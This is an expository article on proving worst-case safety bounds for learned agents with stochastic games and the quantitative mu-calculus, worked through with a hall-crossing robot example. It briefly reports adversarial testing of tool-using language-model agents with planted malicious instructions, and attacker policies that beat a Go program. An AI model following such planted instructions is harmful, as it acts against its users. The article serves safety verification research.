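# Certifying the worst-case safety of learned agents with stochastic games and memoryless strategies

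## What a worst-case safety certificate for a learned agent claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward that measures how well it did, and training adjusts the program to increase that reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. The rule is usually stored in a neural network. Engineers would like to use such policies in self-driving cars and energy systems, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) names the lack of rigorous guarantees as a main obstacle.

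A worst-case safety certificate is a proved upper limit on the probability that an agent running a learned policy ever reaches a state its designers have declared unsafe, whatever its surroundings do within a stated model. One way to obtain a certificate is to model the agent and its surroundings as a finite stochastic game against an opponent.

### States, chance and choice

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, how much fuel it has left, and whether a person is near. Designers mark some states as unsafe. They often make these states absorbing, which means play never leaves them, so a run that enters an unsafe state at any time is still in one when it ends.

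The simplest model is a Markov chain, in which each state has one probability distribution over next states. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a single player who picks one of several actions in each state, and each action has its own distribution over next states. Textbooks usually include rewards too, but these are necessary only for training, not for verification, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out.

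In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, two players with opposed aims choose actions, and chance helps determine the next state. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) lists human-robot control and software that adapts to its surroundings among the uses of this simpler kind. In a concurrent game, both players choose at the same time without seeing each other's move, and their actions together determine the probability distribution over next states. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) illustrate this with a snowball fight in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. One player is hiding and wants to run home dry, while the other has a single snowball and must decide each round whether to throw it.

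A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history of play and may randomise. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Mathematically, a policy is also a strategy, but here "policy" always means the learned rule, and "strategy" means the rule a player in the model follows.

The two players are called Max and Min. Max tries to maximize the probability of an unsafe outcome, and Min tries to minimize it. Max is normally the environment, meaning everything the agent does not control, such as pedestrians and weather. The model leaves their behaviour open, so the proof has to cover the worst case, even though they are not trying to cause a crash.

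The value of a state is the unsafe probability when both sides play as well as possible. Writing τ for Max's strategies and σ for Min's, it is

sup over τ of inf over σ of Pr(unsafe) = inf over σ of sup over τ of Pr(unsafe).

The left side lets Min reply to a known strategy of Max, and the right side lets Max reply to a known strategy of Min. The game has a value only if the two sides are equal. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, cite this equality as a classical theorem for games where the goal is to reach a set of states. The formula uses sup and inf instead of max and min because a best strategy may not exist. In the snowball game without slippery ground, for example, the runner can get home with probability as close to 1 as desired, but never exactly 1.

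### The claim and its quantifiers

The certificate is a claim that, for every start state and every environment strategy in the model, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

The policy and the number p are fixed before the start state and the environment's strategy, which may therefore be the worst ones for that policy. Even an opponent who has studied the network for a year gets no more than p, as long as the opponent does only what the model allows.

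Published certificates differ in these quantifiers. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) requires the probability of failure within k steps to stay below a threshold from every start state. The environment is a fixed function with no adversarial choices, so the only "for every" ranges over start states. (The paper prints an infimum over start states where the worst case needs a supremum.) Bounding failure within k steps is also weaker than bounding the probability of ever failing, because a policy with a small chance of failure per step can pass at k = 20 and still fail almost surely in the long run.

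Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, certify language-model agents that issue commands such as "delete" or "send". They reduce the agent's transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, for instance whether the agent holds write permission. They estimate the transition probabilities from logs, so their bound holds with a chosen confidence over the random draw of those logs. They also assume that the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next.

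p is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, not an estimate of how often things go wrong, and it may be far above the true worst case. Baheri and Wei certified a worst-case risk of 0.072 on a small test grid where they could compute the exact value, which was 0.009.

Finally, the claim concerns whole runs. Many tools for neural networks instead check a single decision, such as whether the network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and the sensors are slightly noisy. This kind of check is useful and takes much less computation, but Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass it at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound.

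### Why test runs do not establish it

A test campaign estimates an agent's average failure rate when start states and surroundings occur in the proportions the testers happened to use. Baheri and Wei ran each of seven agents behind their safety filter for 150 episodes and saw no unsafe outcome, which shows only that each agent's failure rate is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to episodes with the same mix of conditions, including a 0.3 probability of a planted malicious instruction.

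A learned agent can perform much worse in the worst case than on average. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained policies for simulated walking robots, then let attackers slightly alter the robots' sensor readings. One policy scored about 5,666 points undisturbed and −89 under the strongest attack, although its training method was designed to make it robust. These scores measure reward rather than probability of harm, but the probability of harm can also be much higher in the worst case than on average.

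*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained specifically against the superhuman Go program KataGo, that won 973 of 1,000 games. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adapted attack still won 56% of games against the updated program, even when the program searched very deeply before each move.

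Testing an agent against strong attackers helps, but it can only establish a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, while a failed attack proves very little. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers per agent because they had found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were often ineffective against another. A certificate needs an upper bound, which requires an argument that covers all environment strategies at once.

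Logs have the same weakness. In a file-system experiment, Baheri and Wei recorded 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never took either of two dangerous routes. A model that treated the logged frequencies as exact assigned those routes zero probability, so the certified risk was zero. An adversarial controller then caused harm on all 200 random seeds.

### Fixing the policy leaves one player

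At first sight the problem has two players, the agent and the environment. But a trained policy has nothing left to decide. It is a known function, and its randomness, if it has any, is ordinary chance with known odds. One can therefore fold it into the transition probabilities. If δ(s, a, b)(s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the agent plays a and the environment plays b, and π(s)(a) is the probability that the policy plays a in s, then the environment faces an MDP with

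δ_π(s, b)(s′) = Σ_a π(s)(a) · δ(s, a, b)(s′).

Suppose a robot's policy brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. A person who steps out is hit with probability 0.02 if the robot brakes and 0.5 if it does not. The environment's action "step out" therefore leads to a collision with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. The agent is no longer a player in the model, because its policy is already included in these probabilities.

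The remaining task is to find the environment strategy that maximises the unsafe probability and compare that probability with p. This is an easier kind of problem than a game. Grobelna and colleagues recall that comparing the value of an MDP with a threshold takes polynomial time, while nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games.

If the environment has no choices either, the model is a Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds such chains with language models as policies. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of sixteen squares, where a step goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time. The tool turns each reachable state into a written prompt, reads an action from the language model's reply, and adds only the states that action can lead to. Because the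 random seeds are fixed, the same prompt always gives the same action. The result is therefore a Markov chain, and a standard program can compute its exact failure probability.

The folding step requires a policy that depends only on the current state. If the network keeps an internal memory, or the language model reads its own transcript, that memory or transcript must be included in the state, which enlarges the state space.

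### When a second player returns

Sometimes the agent still has choices, as it does under a shield, a filter that blocks risky actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute an action's risk as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and plays as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. For a worst-case guarantee, they treat the environment as an adversary, which makes the calculation a stochastic game where the agent (Min) minimizes this probability and the environment (Max) maximizes it. The same game arises when no policy exists yet and a designer wants the safest one.

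A filter does not always add a second player, though. Baheri and Wei fix the filter and want a bound that still holds if the language model behind it is replaced. They take the worst case over every controller that obeys the filter, so the agent itself plays Max and there is no Min player. Before solving anything, one has to ask whose choices can be relied on for safety and whose must be treated as worst-case.

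The model can also include a second player. Real agents usually have infinitely many states, because positions and speeds are continuous. A finite abstraction groups these into finitely many abstract states. Within one abstract state, the policy may brake in some real states and drive on in others, so the abstraction must allow both. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which predates their 2022 paper, gives this choice to the maximising side. The worst-case probability in the finite model is then never below the real one, and an abstraction with this property is called sound.

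In Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper, the abstraction gives even the transition probabilities only as intervals, and a separate player chooses the exact values. If that player also maximises, the two players act as a single player and the result is a valid upper bound. If it minimises, the players are opponents and the result reflects a favourable reading of the abstraction, so it cannot serve as a certificate. Bacci and Parker suggest using this result to decide where to refine the model.

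### A running example

A wheeled robot crosses a hall where people walk about. Its policy is fixed and built into the transition probabilities, so only the environment chooses. The model has four states: *clear* (nobody near), *close* (a person within reach), *unsafe* (a collision) and *goal* (the far side). The last two are absorbing.

| State | Environment's choice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
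| clear | calm | close 0.1, goal 0.9 |
| clear | crowd | close 0.5, goal 0.5 |
| close | press | unsafe 0.2, goal 0.8 |
| close | shadow | unsafe 0.15, clear 0.85 |

Under *press*, the person walks straight at the robot. Under *shadow*, the person trails it, which is less dangerous at that moment but usually returns the robot to *clear* before it has crossed the hall.

The requirement is that the unsafe probability from *clear* is at most 0.15, whatever the environment does. Testers who met only *calm* and *press* would record collisions in about 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of crossings. This is below the limit but doesn't show that the requirement holds, because the environment has other choices and may change its behaviour each time the robot returns to *clear*.

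Settling the question for this robot, or for a much larger agent, takes five steps:

1. State the requirement as a formula of the quantitative mu-calculus, a logic whose formulas take values between 0 and 1.
2. Check that the model meets the conditions of the theorem that lets both players ignore history, which McIver and Morgan, in *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, prove for finite turn-based games.
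3. Build a finite abstraction of the policy and its environment.
4. Bound the error that the abstraction adds.
5. Solve the resulting game and check the answer.

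## Writing the requirement as a formula with an order of moves

The robot in the hall must have a collision probability of at most 0.15 from *clear*, whatever the environment does. This requirement does not specify whether a pedestrian sees the action a policy has picked at random before moving, which can greatly change the worst-case probability. A formula of the quantitative mu-calculus (qMμ) specifies the order of moves through the order of its operators.

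### The clauses of the logic

A formula in qMμ has a value between 0 and 1 in each state, with 0 replacing the "false" of ordinary logic and 1 replacing "true". The value may be a probability or, more generally, an expected payoff on that scale. McIver and Morgan build formulas from eight clauses, each of which can be read as arithmetic or as a move in a game.

| Clause | Value in state s | Move in the game |
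|---|---|---|
| constant A | A(s), a fixed number for each state | play ends and pays A(s) |
| chance step {k}φ | the average of φ over the next states, weighted by their probabilities under k | chance picks the next state, then play continues with φ |
| maximum φ ⊔ ψ | the larger of φ(s) and ψ(s) | Max picks φ or ψ |
| minimum φ ⊓ ψ | the smaller of φ(s) and ψ(s) | Min picks φ or ψ |
| test (φ if G, else ψ) | φ(s) if G is true in s, otherwise ψ(s) | play follows the test, and nobody chooses |
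| variable X | the current value of X in s | play goes back to the μ or ν that introduced X |
| least fixed point μX. φ | the smallest solution of X = φ | play continues with φ, and going round for ever pays 0 |
| greatest fixed point νX. φ | the largest solution of X = φ | play continues with φ, and going round for ever pays 1 |

For a finite set of moves b, max_b is short for a chain of ⊔ and min_b for a chain of ⊓.

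The last two clauses are well defined only if solutions exist. The grammar has no negation, so raising the value of X in any state never lowers the value of a formula containing X. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest and a largest solution.

The chance step has one unusual feature, which McIver and Morgan take from the "game rounds" that Hugh Everett studied in 1957. The probabilities of the next states may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance that play stops at once, in an extra payoff state $, and pays out. Suppose a step leads to state H with probability 1/4, to state T with probability 1/4, and otherwise stops and pays 0.80. The stop contributes 1/2 × 0.80 = 0.40 to the average, and the model stores this contribution directly as k(s)($). The exact rule for a chance step is therefore

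({k}φ)(s) = k(s)($) + Σ_s′ k(s)(s′) · φ(s′).

In the robot example, a collision can end the game with a payoff of 1, and arrival at the far side can end it with a payoff of 0. Play then continues only in the states *clear* and *close*.

### The gambling game

A position in the game consists of the part of the formula still to play and the current state. Play starts with the whole formula and a start state, and follows the right-hand column of the table. It either ends with a payoff or goes on forever.

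McIver and Morgan (2006), in *A Novel Stochastic Game Via the Quantitative µ-calculus*, give a small example, {k}(1 ⊓ μX. X). A fair coin sets the state, and then Min chooses between a payoff of 1 and the empty loop μX. X. The loop never ends and pays 0, so Min takes it whatever the coin shows, and the formula has value 0. With ν in place of μ, the loop also pays 1, so the value is 1 whichever Min chooses.

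When one loop contains another, an endless play may go round both, so the rules must determine which loop sets the payoff. Each time play enters a μ or a ν, that loop gets a new colour, which comes up again whenever play returns to the loop's variable. An inner loop that play leaves and re-enters therefore gets a different colour each time. In any endless play, exactly one colour comes up infinitely often. It belongs to the outermost loop that play keeps returning to, and the payoff is 0 if that loop is a μ and 1 if it is a ν.

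For some games, neither payoff is right for endless plays. In the 2006 paper, Min offers Max a share of twenty coins, Max accepts or refuses, and a refusal leads to a new offer. Endless haggling ought to count as a draw, so McIver and Morgan add fixed points that give endless plays a value in between, such as 1/2. Safety requirements rarely need this, since a run that continues forever without harm is safe.

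McIver and Morgan prove that the arithmetic and game readings agree in a finite model. The game has a value, because minimax equals maximin, and that value equals the result of the arithmetic. The players can achieve it with memoryless strategies, under conditions that the next step of the procedure checks. *On the Equivalence of Game and Denotational Semantics for the Probabilistic µ-Calculus* (Mio, 2012) extends the agreement to models with infinitely many states, as long as each chance step has at most countably many outcomes. A model of a robot with continuous position noise does not meet that condition.

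### The formula for ever becoming unsafe

Let x(s) be the highest probability, over all environment strategies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. If s is unsafe already, x(s) = 1. Otherwise the environment picks a move b, chance picks the next state s′ with probability δ_π(s, b)(s′), and the risk from then on is x(s′). The environment picks the move that makes the average risk largest, so

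x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise x(s) = max_b Σ_s′ δ_π(s, b)(s′) · x(s′).

In qMμ this becomes

Reach = μX. (1 if unsafe, else max_b {b}X),

where {b} is the chance step under the environment's move b, with the policy already folded into the probabilities.

The equation can have many solutions, so it is not enough by itself. In the four-state version of the running example, *goal* is absorbing, so its equation is x(goal) = x(goal), which any number satisfies. Setting x to 1 in all four states solves the whole system, although a robot that has crossed the hall is in no danger. The least solution, or least fixed point, gives *goal* the value 0. In general, it counts only the risk of reaching the target after finitely many steps. *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003) shows that applying the right-hand side k times, starting from 0, gives the highest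 probability of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, and that the least fixed point is the limit of these probabilities as k grows.

With *unsafe* at 1 and *goal* at 0, the formula gives two equations for the robot:

x(clear) = max(0.1 · x(close), 0.5 · x(close))

x(close) = max(0.2, 0.15 + 0.85 · x(clear))

The environment chooses between *calm* and *crowd* in the first line and between *press* and *shadow* in the second. The term 0.85 · x(clear) is the risk that remains when a person shadowing the robot sends it back to *clear*. The requirement is x(clear) ≤ 0.15.

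### The dual formula

One can also measure safety directly:

Safe = νY. (0 if unsafe, else min_b {b}Y).

The environment is the same opponent as before, but its choice now appears as a minimum because the number is the chance of staying safe, which the opponent plays to make as small as possible.

The values of Reach and Safe add up to 1 in every state. To see why, take any solution x of the equation for Reach and put y = 1 − x. In an unsafe state y = 1 − 1 = 0, as the equation for Safe demands. In any other state

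1 − max_b Σ_s′ δ_π(s, b)(s′) · x(s′) = min_b Σ_s′ δ_π(s, b)(s′) · (1 − x(s′)),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So y solves the equation for Safe, and the same steps work backwards. Solutions therefore come in pairs x and 1 − x, and the smallest x belongs to the largest y. That is also why μ must turn into ν. With the wrong sign the four-state model gives nonsense: Reach with ν is 1 everywhere, and Safe with μ is 0 everywhere.

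Mio notes that every closed formula has a dual of this kind, whose value is 1 minus the original. Payoff states make the duality work for steps that may stop. A stop with a payoff of 0.80 in one formula has a payoff of 0.20 in its dual, and a payoff of 0 becomes 1. McIver and Morgan's proof uses this duality, so it requires payoffs.

### An agent that still has choices

Under a shield, or before any policy exists, the agent chooses too. Its choice appears as a minimum over its actions a:

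μX. (1 if unsafe, else min_a max_b {a, b}X).

Read from the outside in, min_a max_b means that the agent commits to an action, the environment sees it and replies, and then the next state is drawn at random. Writing max_b min_a instead lets the agent see the environment's move before choosing its own. The states and probabilities are the same, but this second game can have a much lower value. A designer who cannot show that the agent observes the environment's move in time should use min_a max_b.

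### A requirement that has no end

Some tasks never finish. A cleaning robot should return to its charging point again and again, for ever, without becoming unsafe. One fixed point cannot express this, but two can:

Patrol = νY. μX. (0 if unsafe, else (min_b {b}Y if at the charger, else min_b {b}X)).

In an ordinary state, play goes round the inner μ loop. At the charger, it goes round the outer ν loop and enters the inner one afresh. If the robot reaches the charger infinitely often, the outer loop's colour recurs forever and the payoff is 1. If it reaches the charger only finitely often, only an inner colour recurs and the payoff is 0. The payoff is also 0 if the robot collides. The value is the probability of success that the robot can guarantee whatever the environment does.

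The order of the two signs matters. With μY. νX. in front of the same body, the value is the worst-case probability that the robot stays safe but visits the charger only finitely often, which is not a useful guarantee. The dual of Patrol gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, because its value is the highest probability that the robot becomes unsafe or stops returning to its charger.

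In the general pattern that de Alfaro describes, each state has a number, and a run is good if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A formula with one fixed point per number, alternating between μ and ν, then computes the probability of a good run. For Patrol, once the unsafe states are absorbing, the charger gets 2 and all other states get 1.

### Who sees what

Suppose an agent picks left or right with probability 1/2 each and becomes unsafe if the environment picks the same side. Let k be the agent's random pick, L the constant that is 1 if the pick was left and 0 otherwise, and R the constant that is 1 if the pick was right and 0 otherwise.

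If the environment commits first, the formula is {k}L ⊔ {k}R. Each side of the ⊔ averages to 1/2, so the value is 1/2. If the environment sees the pick, the formula is {k}(L ⊔ R). One of L and R is always 1, so the value is 1. The two formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) uses the same convention for game-playing programs. Each problem starts with a row of maximum, minimum and chance quantifiers, and its value is defined by taking them in order from the left.

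Folding a random policy into the transition probabilities makes the environment commit to a move before the robot's action is known, because the maximum over b in Reach stands outside the chance step, which includes the policy's random pick. In the earlier example, the robot brakes with probability 0.9, and a person who steps out is hit with probability 0.068 on average, but 0.5 if the robot drives on. Suppose the person can also follow close behind. This leads to a collision with probability 0.1 if the robot brakes and 0 if it drives on, which averages 0.09. A person who must commit can therefore cause a collision with probability at most 0.09. A person who sees the brake lights can follow when the robot brakes and step out when it drives on, which raises the probability to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If real people can react within the step, 0.09 is not a valid bound. To account for such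 reactions, the model needs an extra state that records the robot's pick before the environment moves. A deterministic policy needs no such state because it makes no random pick.

When in doubt, one can let the environment look, because this can only raise the bound. Suppose chance produces outcome i with probability p_i, and x(i, b) is the risk if the environment then plays b. For any fixed b, x(i, b) is at most max_c x(i, c) for every i. Multiplying by p_i and adding up gives

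Σ_i p_i · x(i, b) ≤ Σ_i p_i · max_c x(i, c).

This holds for every b, including the best one, so max_b Σ_i p_i · x(i, b) is no larger than the right-hand side. The same reasoning gives max_b min_a x(a, b) ≤ min_a max_b x(a, b) when the hidden move is chosen by the agent rather than at random.

These inequalities cover one step, but the formula repeats the step without limit. Let f be the body of the formula in which the environment commits and g the body in which it looks, so that f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x. Let z be the least fixed point of g. Then f(z) ≤ g(z) = z. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the least fixed point of f is the smallest function x with f(x) ≤ x, so it is at most z. Letting the environment look therefore gives a sound bound for any length of play, but the bound may be loose. In the left-or-right game, it is 1 when the true value may be 1/2.

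Often both sides move at once, without seeing each other's choice. McIver and Morgan's logic has no clause for this, but de Alfaro's version has a step operator that lets both players randomise and takes the best average one of them can guarantee. In his example, each player picks a bit, and the first player wins if the bits match. With a single round, the best guarantee is 1/2. If the players may repeat the round until the bits match, the first player wins with probability 1, since random picks produce a match within k rounds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k). An agent that must avoid a match therefore has a 1/2 chance of staying safe in one round if it hides its pick, but hiding does not protect it if it must keep picking forever.

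The repeated game also shows why we ask for probabilities rather than certainty. In a yes-or-no logic, the first player cannot guarantee a match, because the second player's bits may differ every time, and the second player cannot guarantee that the bits never match. With probabilities, the first player can guarantee their goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, and these add up to 1 as they should.

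### When the value is not the probability of the property

A formula can easily look like a statement about runs but have a different value from that statement. McIver and Morgan show this with the temporal formula AF AX p, which the logician Moshe Vardi had used as a challenge. It means roughly "on every path, eventually, p holds in every next state", but its exact meaning is notoriously hard to grasp.

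Their model has two states. From A, the step k leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. From B it always leads to A. The constant atB is 1 in B and 0 in A, and the formula is

Ψ = μX. ({k}atB ⊔ {k}X).

Max has to decide before each step whether to stop after it and collect atB, or to go round again. Its equations are

x(A) = max(1/2, 1/2 · x(A) + 1/2 · x(B)) and x(B) = max(0, x(A)),

and the least solution is 1/2 in both states. Stopping from A is a bet on a fair coin, and waiting only leads to the same bet again. Yet the corresponding property of paths, that at some point the next state is B, holds with probability 1. The only path on which it fails stays in A for ever, and that path has probability 0. If Max may decide after the step, the formula is μX. {k}(atB ⊔ X), and its value is 1 as well.

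In a certificate, this error would understate the risk. If B were a collision and Max the environment, Ψ would give a risk of 1/2 even when a collision is certain. Reach avoids this error because a test, not a player, decides when play stops, so a collision counts even if the environment didn't announce it in advance.

De Alfaro gives an example where the gap is even wider, although nothing is left to chance. It has three states, s, t and u. In s the opponent may stay or move to t, from t play goes to u, and it stays in u forever. The property is that play eventually remains in the set {s, u}. Every run satisfies it, since a run either stays in s or ends up in u. The natural-looking formula is μX. (pre(X) ⊔ νY. (B ⊓ pre(Y))), where pre is a step whose next state the opponent chooses and B is 1 in s and u and 0 in t. Its value in s is nevertheless 0, because the player who wants the property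 must name a moment after which play will never leave the set, and the opponent can stay in s until that moment and then move to t.

De Alfaro gives a condition that rules out such surprises. All fixed-point signs must be at the front of the formula, every minimum outside the step operator must have a yes-or-no test as one of its arguments, and only fixed-point variables may follow a step. He calls such formulas strongly deterministic. Their value equals the best average a player can guarantee when the same formula is evaluated on single runs. Reach, Safe and Patrol all fit this form if the environment's choice and the chance step count as a single operator. Ψ does not, because a constant follows its step.

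A designer who wants a path probability can also start from the path property. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". As McIver and Morgan report, Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar showed in 2001 how to turn any LTL property into a qMμ formula whose value is the greatest probability with which a player can force it, even when both players move at once. They convert the property into a finite automaton that reads the run, add the automaton's state to the game's state, and write the alternating formula for the result. For the AF AX property, this construction gives a formula that differs from Ψ and has value 1. It does not replace McIver and Morgan's reading, because a designer sometimes means the game itself, with its early decisions.

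### Threshold logics

The best-known alternative is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its formulas are true or false, as Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, explains, and its main operator compares the probability of a path property with a threshold. The robot's requirement is

P≤0.15 [ F unsafe ],

where F means "eventually". On an MDP, as Kwiatkowska spells out in lecture slides, such a formula is true only if the comparison holds for every strategy. An upper limit therefore holds exactly when the maximum probability over strategies meets it, a point made in a PRISM tutorial. PRISM is a model checker, a program that verifies properties of probabilistic models automatically. Users who want the number rather than a yes or no can write the query Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ], which, according to PRISM's *The P operator*, returns the maximum over all strategies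 and can also produce a strategy that attains it.

This maximum is the value of Reach. PCTL is enough if the policy is fixed, the environment is the only player, and the requirement is to avoid a set of states, as in the running example. If the abstraction gives transition probabilities only as intervals, the query needs a second "max" for the choice of probabilities within the intervals. PRISM writes this query as Pmaxmax=?, while the similar-looking Pmaxmin=? uses the probabilities most favourable to safety.

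qMμ becomes necessary when two players oppose each other, when the order of moves within a step matters, or when the outcome is a payoff. McIver and Morgan's main example is an investor who may reserve shares on the first day of any month and sell them a month later. The price moves at random between 0 and 10 dollars, under a cap that slowly falls. If the investor waits, the market may bar a reservation the next month, but never two months running. The formula is

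μX. ({month}Sold ⊔ {month}(X ⊓ {month}X)),

with the investor as Max and the market as Min. Its value is the best expected sale price, not the probability of any event. When the price starts at 5 dollars with even odds of rising and the cap at 10, reserving at once yields 5.00 dollars on average and optimal play yields 5.52. The version of PRISM that McIver and Morgan used could treat every choice as a maximum or every choice as a minimum but could not mix them, so they exported its transition tables and did the alternation in a separate program.

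PCTL in turn can express properties that qMμ cannot, because it allows thresholds inside a formula, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually reaches a state from which the collision probability is at most 0.01". Mio, in *Probabilistic Modal µ-Calculus with Independent Product*, names this as a shortcoming of the probabilistic mu-calculus and repairs part of it by adding multiplication, which stands for independent attempts. With infinitely many independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 if the property has any positive probability, such as 1/2, and 0 if it has probability 0. The extended logic can therefore test whether a probability is above 0 or equal to 1, but not whether it meets a threshold such as 0.01. This limitation hardly matters for a worst-case certificate, because its only threshold is the outermost one, and anyone can compare the value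 with p after computing it.

### Limits on the environment

For any certificate to be informative, "whatever the environment does" must refer to a limited set of moves. If the environment could move from every state straight to *unsafe*, the maximum in Reach would select that move, and the value would be 1 in every state, which is a correct but useless bound. The limits on the environment's moves are assumptions about the world that enter through the model.

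The simplest limit on a certificate is that it covers only the moves in the model. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, modellers usually represent whatever they do not know about a system's behaviour as a set of choices, and verification covers every way of making them. In *close*, the robot's model gives people two moves, *press* and *shadow*. It has no move for throwing a bag under the wheels, so the certificate does not cover someone who does that.

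A limit can also apply to a probability. McIver and Morgan's *Games, probability and the quantitative µ-calculus qMµ* considers a company that wants to delay a software launch to improve quality, while a rival may publish first with probability at most p in each period. The rival has two moves, publishing with probability exactly p or never publishing, and mixing them produces every probability from 0 to p. If the profit is quality minus cost, all of it is lost once the rival publishes, and p is 1/3, the best profit the company can guarantee is 8/9 of what one period of work adds. Waiting either two or three periods achieves this, since 2 × (2/3)² = 3 × (2/3)³ = 8/9. With p = 1, the guaranteed profit drops to 0. The company is Max and the rival is Min here, so the useless answer is 0 instead of 1.

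The running example has such a limit. *Calm* brings a person within reach with probability 0.1 and *crowd* with probability 0.5, so together they cover every probability in between. The certificate depends on the assumption that the true probability never exceeds 0.5, so it does not apply on a day when the probability is 0.7.

Other limits depend on history, such as the rule that the market may not bar the investor twice in a row. The investor's formula builds this rule into its structure. After a bar, one month passes before the formula returns to X, and the market has no move in between. For an agent, it is usually simpler to record the history in the state. If each person presses at most once per crossing, one extra bit records whether the press has happened, and the move is no longer available once the bit is set. Each such bit can double the number of states.

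The requirement also needs a time limit. Suppose the robot starts a new crossing whenever it finishes one, and each crossing ends in a collision with probability 0.02, as it did for the testers who met only *calm* and *press*. The probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 0.87, after 100 crossings, and 1 over an unlimited number. Reach then has the value 1 for every robot whose risk per crossing stays above some fixed positive number. One remedy is to count crossings in the state and stop at a fixed number. Another is to use the payoff state, so that after each safe crossing the robot retires with probability 0.01, which pays 0. The lifetime risk is then 0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), about 0.67. De Alfaro studies this second device, called discounting, in a separate logic where reaching the target after k steps counts α^k for a factor α below 1. A discounted value is a lifetime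 probability only if the agent actually stops at that rate.

The bound can allow for assumptions that sometimes fail. Suppose the certified limit is p, and the surroundings break an assumption during a run with probability at most q. An unsafe run either becomes unsafe before any assumption is broken, which has probability at most p, or includes a broken assumption, which has probability at most q. The total risk is therefore at most p + q. The value of q has to come from evidence outside the model, because an opponent in the game who was free to break the assumptions would do so every time.

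## When memoryless strategies are enough

The maximum in Reach is taken over every environment strategy, including those whose moves depend on the whole run so far. Even the four-state robot model has infinitely many such strategies, too many to check one by one. But it has only four deterministic memoryless strategies, because the environment has two moves in *clear* and two in *close*. If one of these four does as much harm as any strategy with memory, four short calculations are enough to determine whether the model meets the requirement.

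A theorem guarantees that memoryless strategies are enough in finite turn-based games. Its conditions are easy to violate when the game models a learned agent, and some violations make the computed risk too low.

### Everett's recursive games

An early result of this kind, from Everett's *Recursive Games* (1955, published in 1957), already covers Reach. It concerns games that give a payoff only when they stop. *Uniform Value in Recursive Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2000) defines these as games in which both players choose at the same time in every round. Some states are absorbing and have a fixed payoff. All other states give no payoff, so a play that never stops has a payoff of 0. Reach has this form, with a payoff of 1 in *unsafe* and 0 in *goal*.

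Everett proved that such a game has a value if it has finitely many states and moves. He also showed that, for every ε > 0, each player has a memoryless strategy, possibly randomised, that guarantees the value to within ε. Game theorists call such a strategy ε-optimal, and they often call memoryless strategies stationary. Everett's games are harder than Shapley's games of 1953, which stop with probability 1. Domanskii's *Recursive game* attributes the extra difficulty to the possibility of endless play.

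The ε is unavoidable when players move simultaneously, as the snowball game shows. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work it out. Suppose that in each round the runner runs with probability ε and hides otherwise, while the opponent throws with probability x. A runner who runs into a throw loses. If the opponent throws while the runner hides, the snowball is gone and the runner gets home, and a runner who runs while the opponent waits gets home too. If one hides and the other waits, the round repeats. The runner's chance of getting home is

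1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)),

which is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. The runner can therefore get as close to 1 as they like by making ε small. With ε = 0, however, they hide forever and never get home. Any strategy that runs with positive probability in some round risks a hit in that round, so no strategy achieves exactly 1.

### The theorem for finite turn-based games

If only one player chooses at a time, the ε disappears. McIver and Morgan prove that for every closed qMμ formula φ and every state s of a finite model,

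sup over τ of inf over σ of E(payoff) = value of φ in s = inf over σ of sup over τ of E(payoff).

Each player also has a deterministic memoryless strategy that achieves this value against every opposing strategy, including those with memory. Everett's theorem covers a single loop with a payoff of 0 if play never ends. McIver and Morgan allow any number of loops, nested in any way and with both signs, but unlike Everett, they don't allow simultaneous moves.

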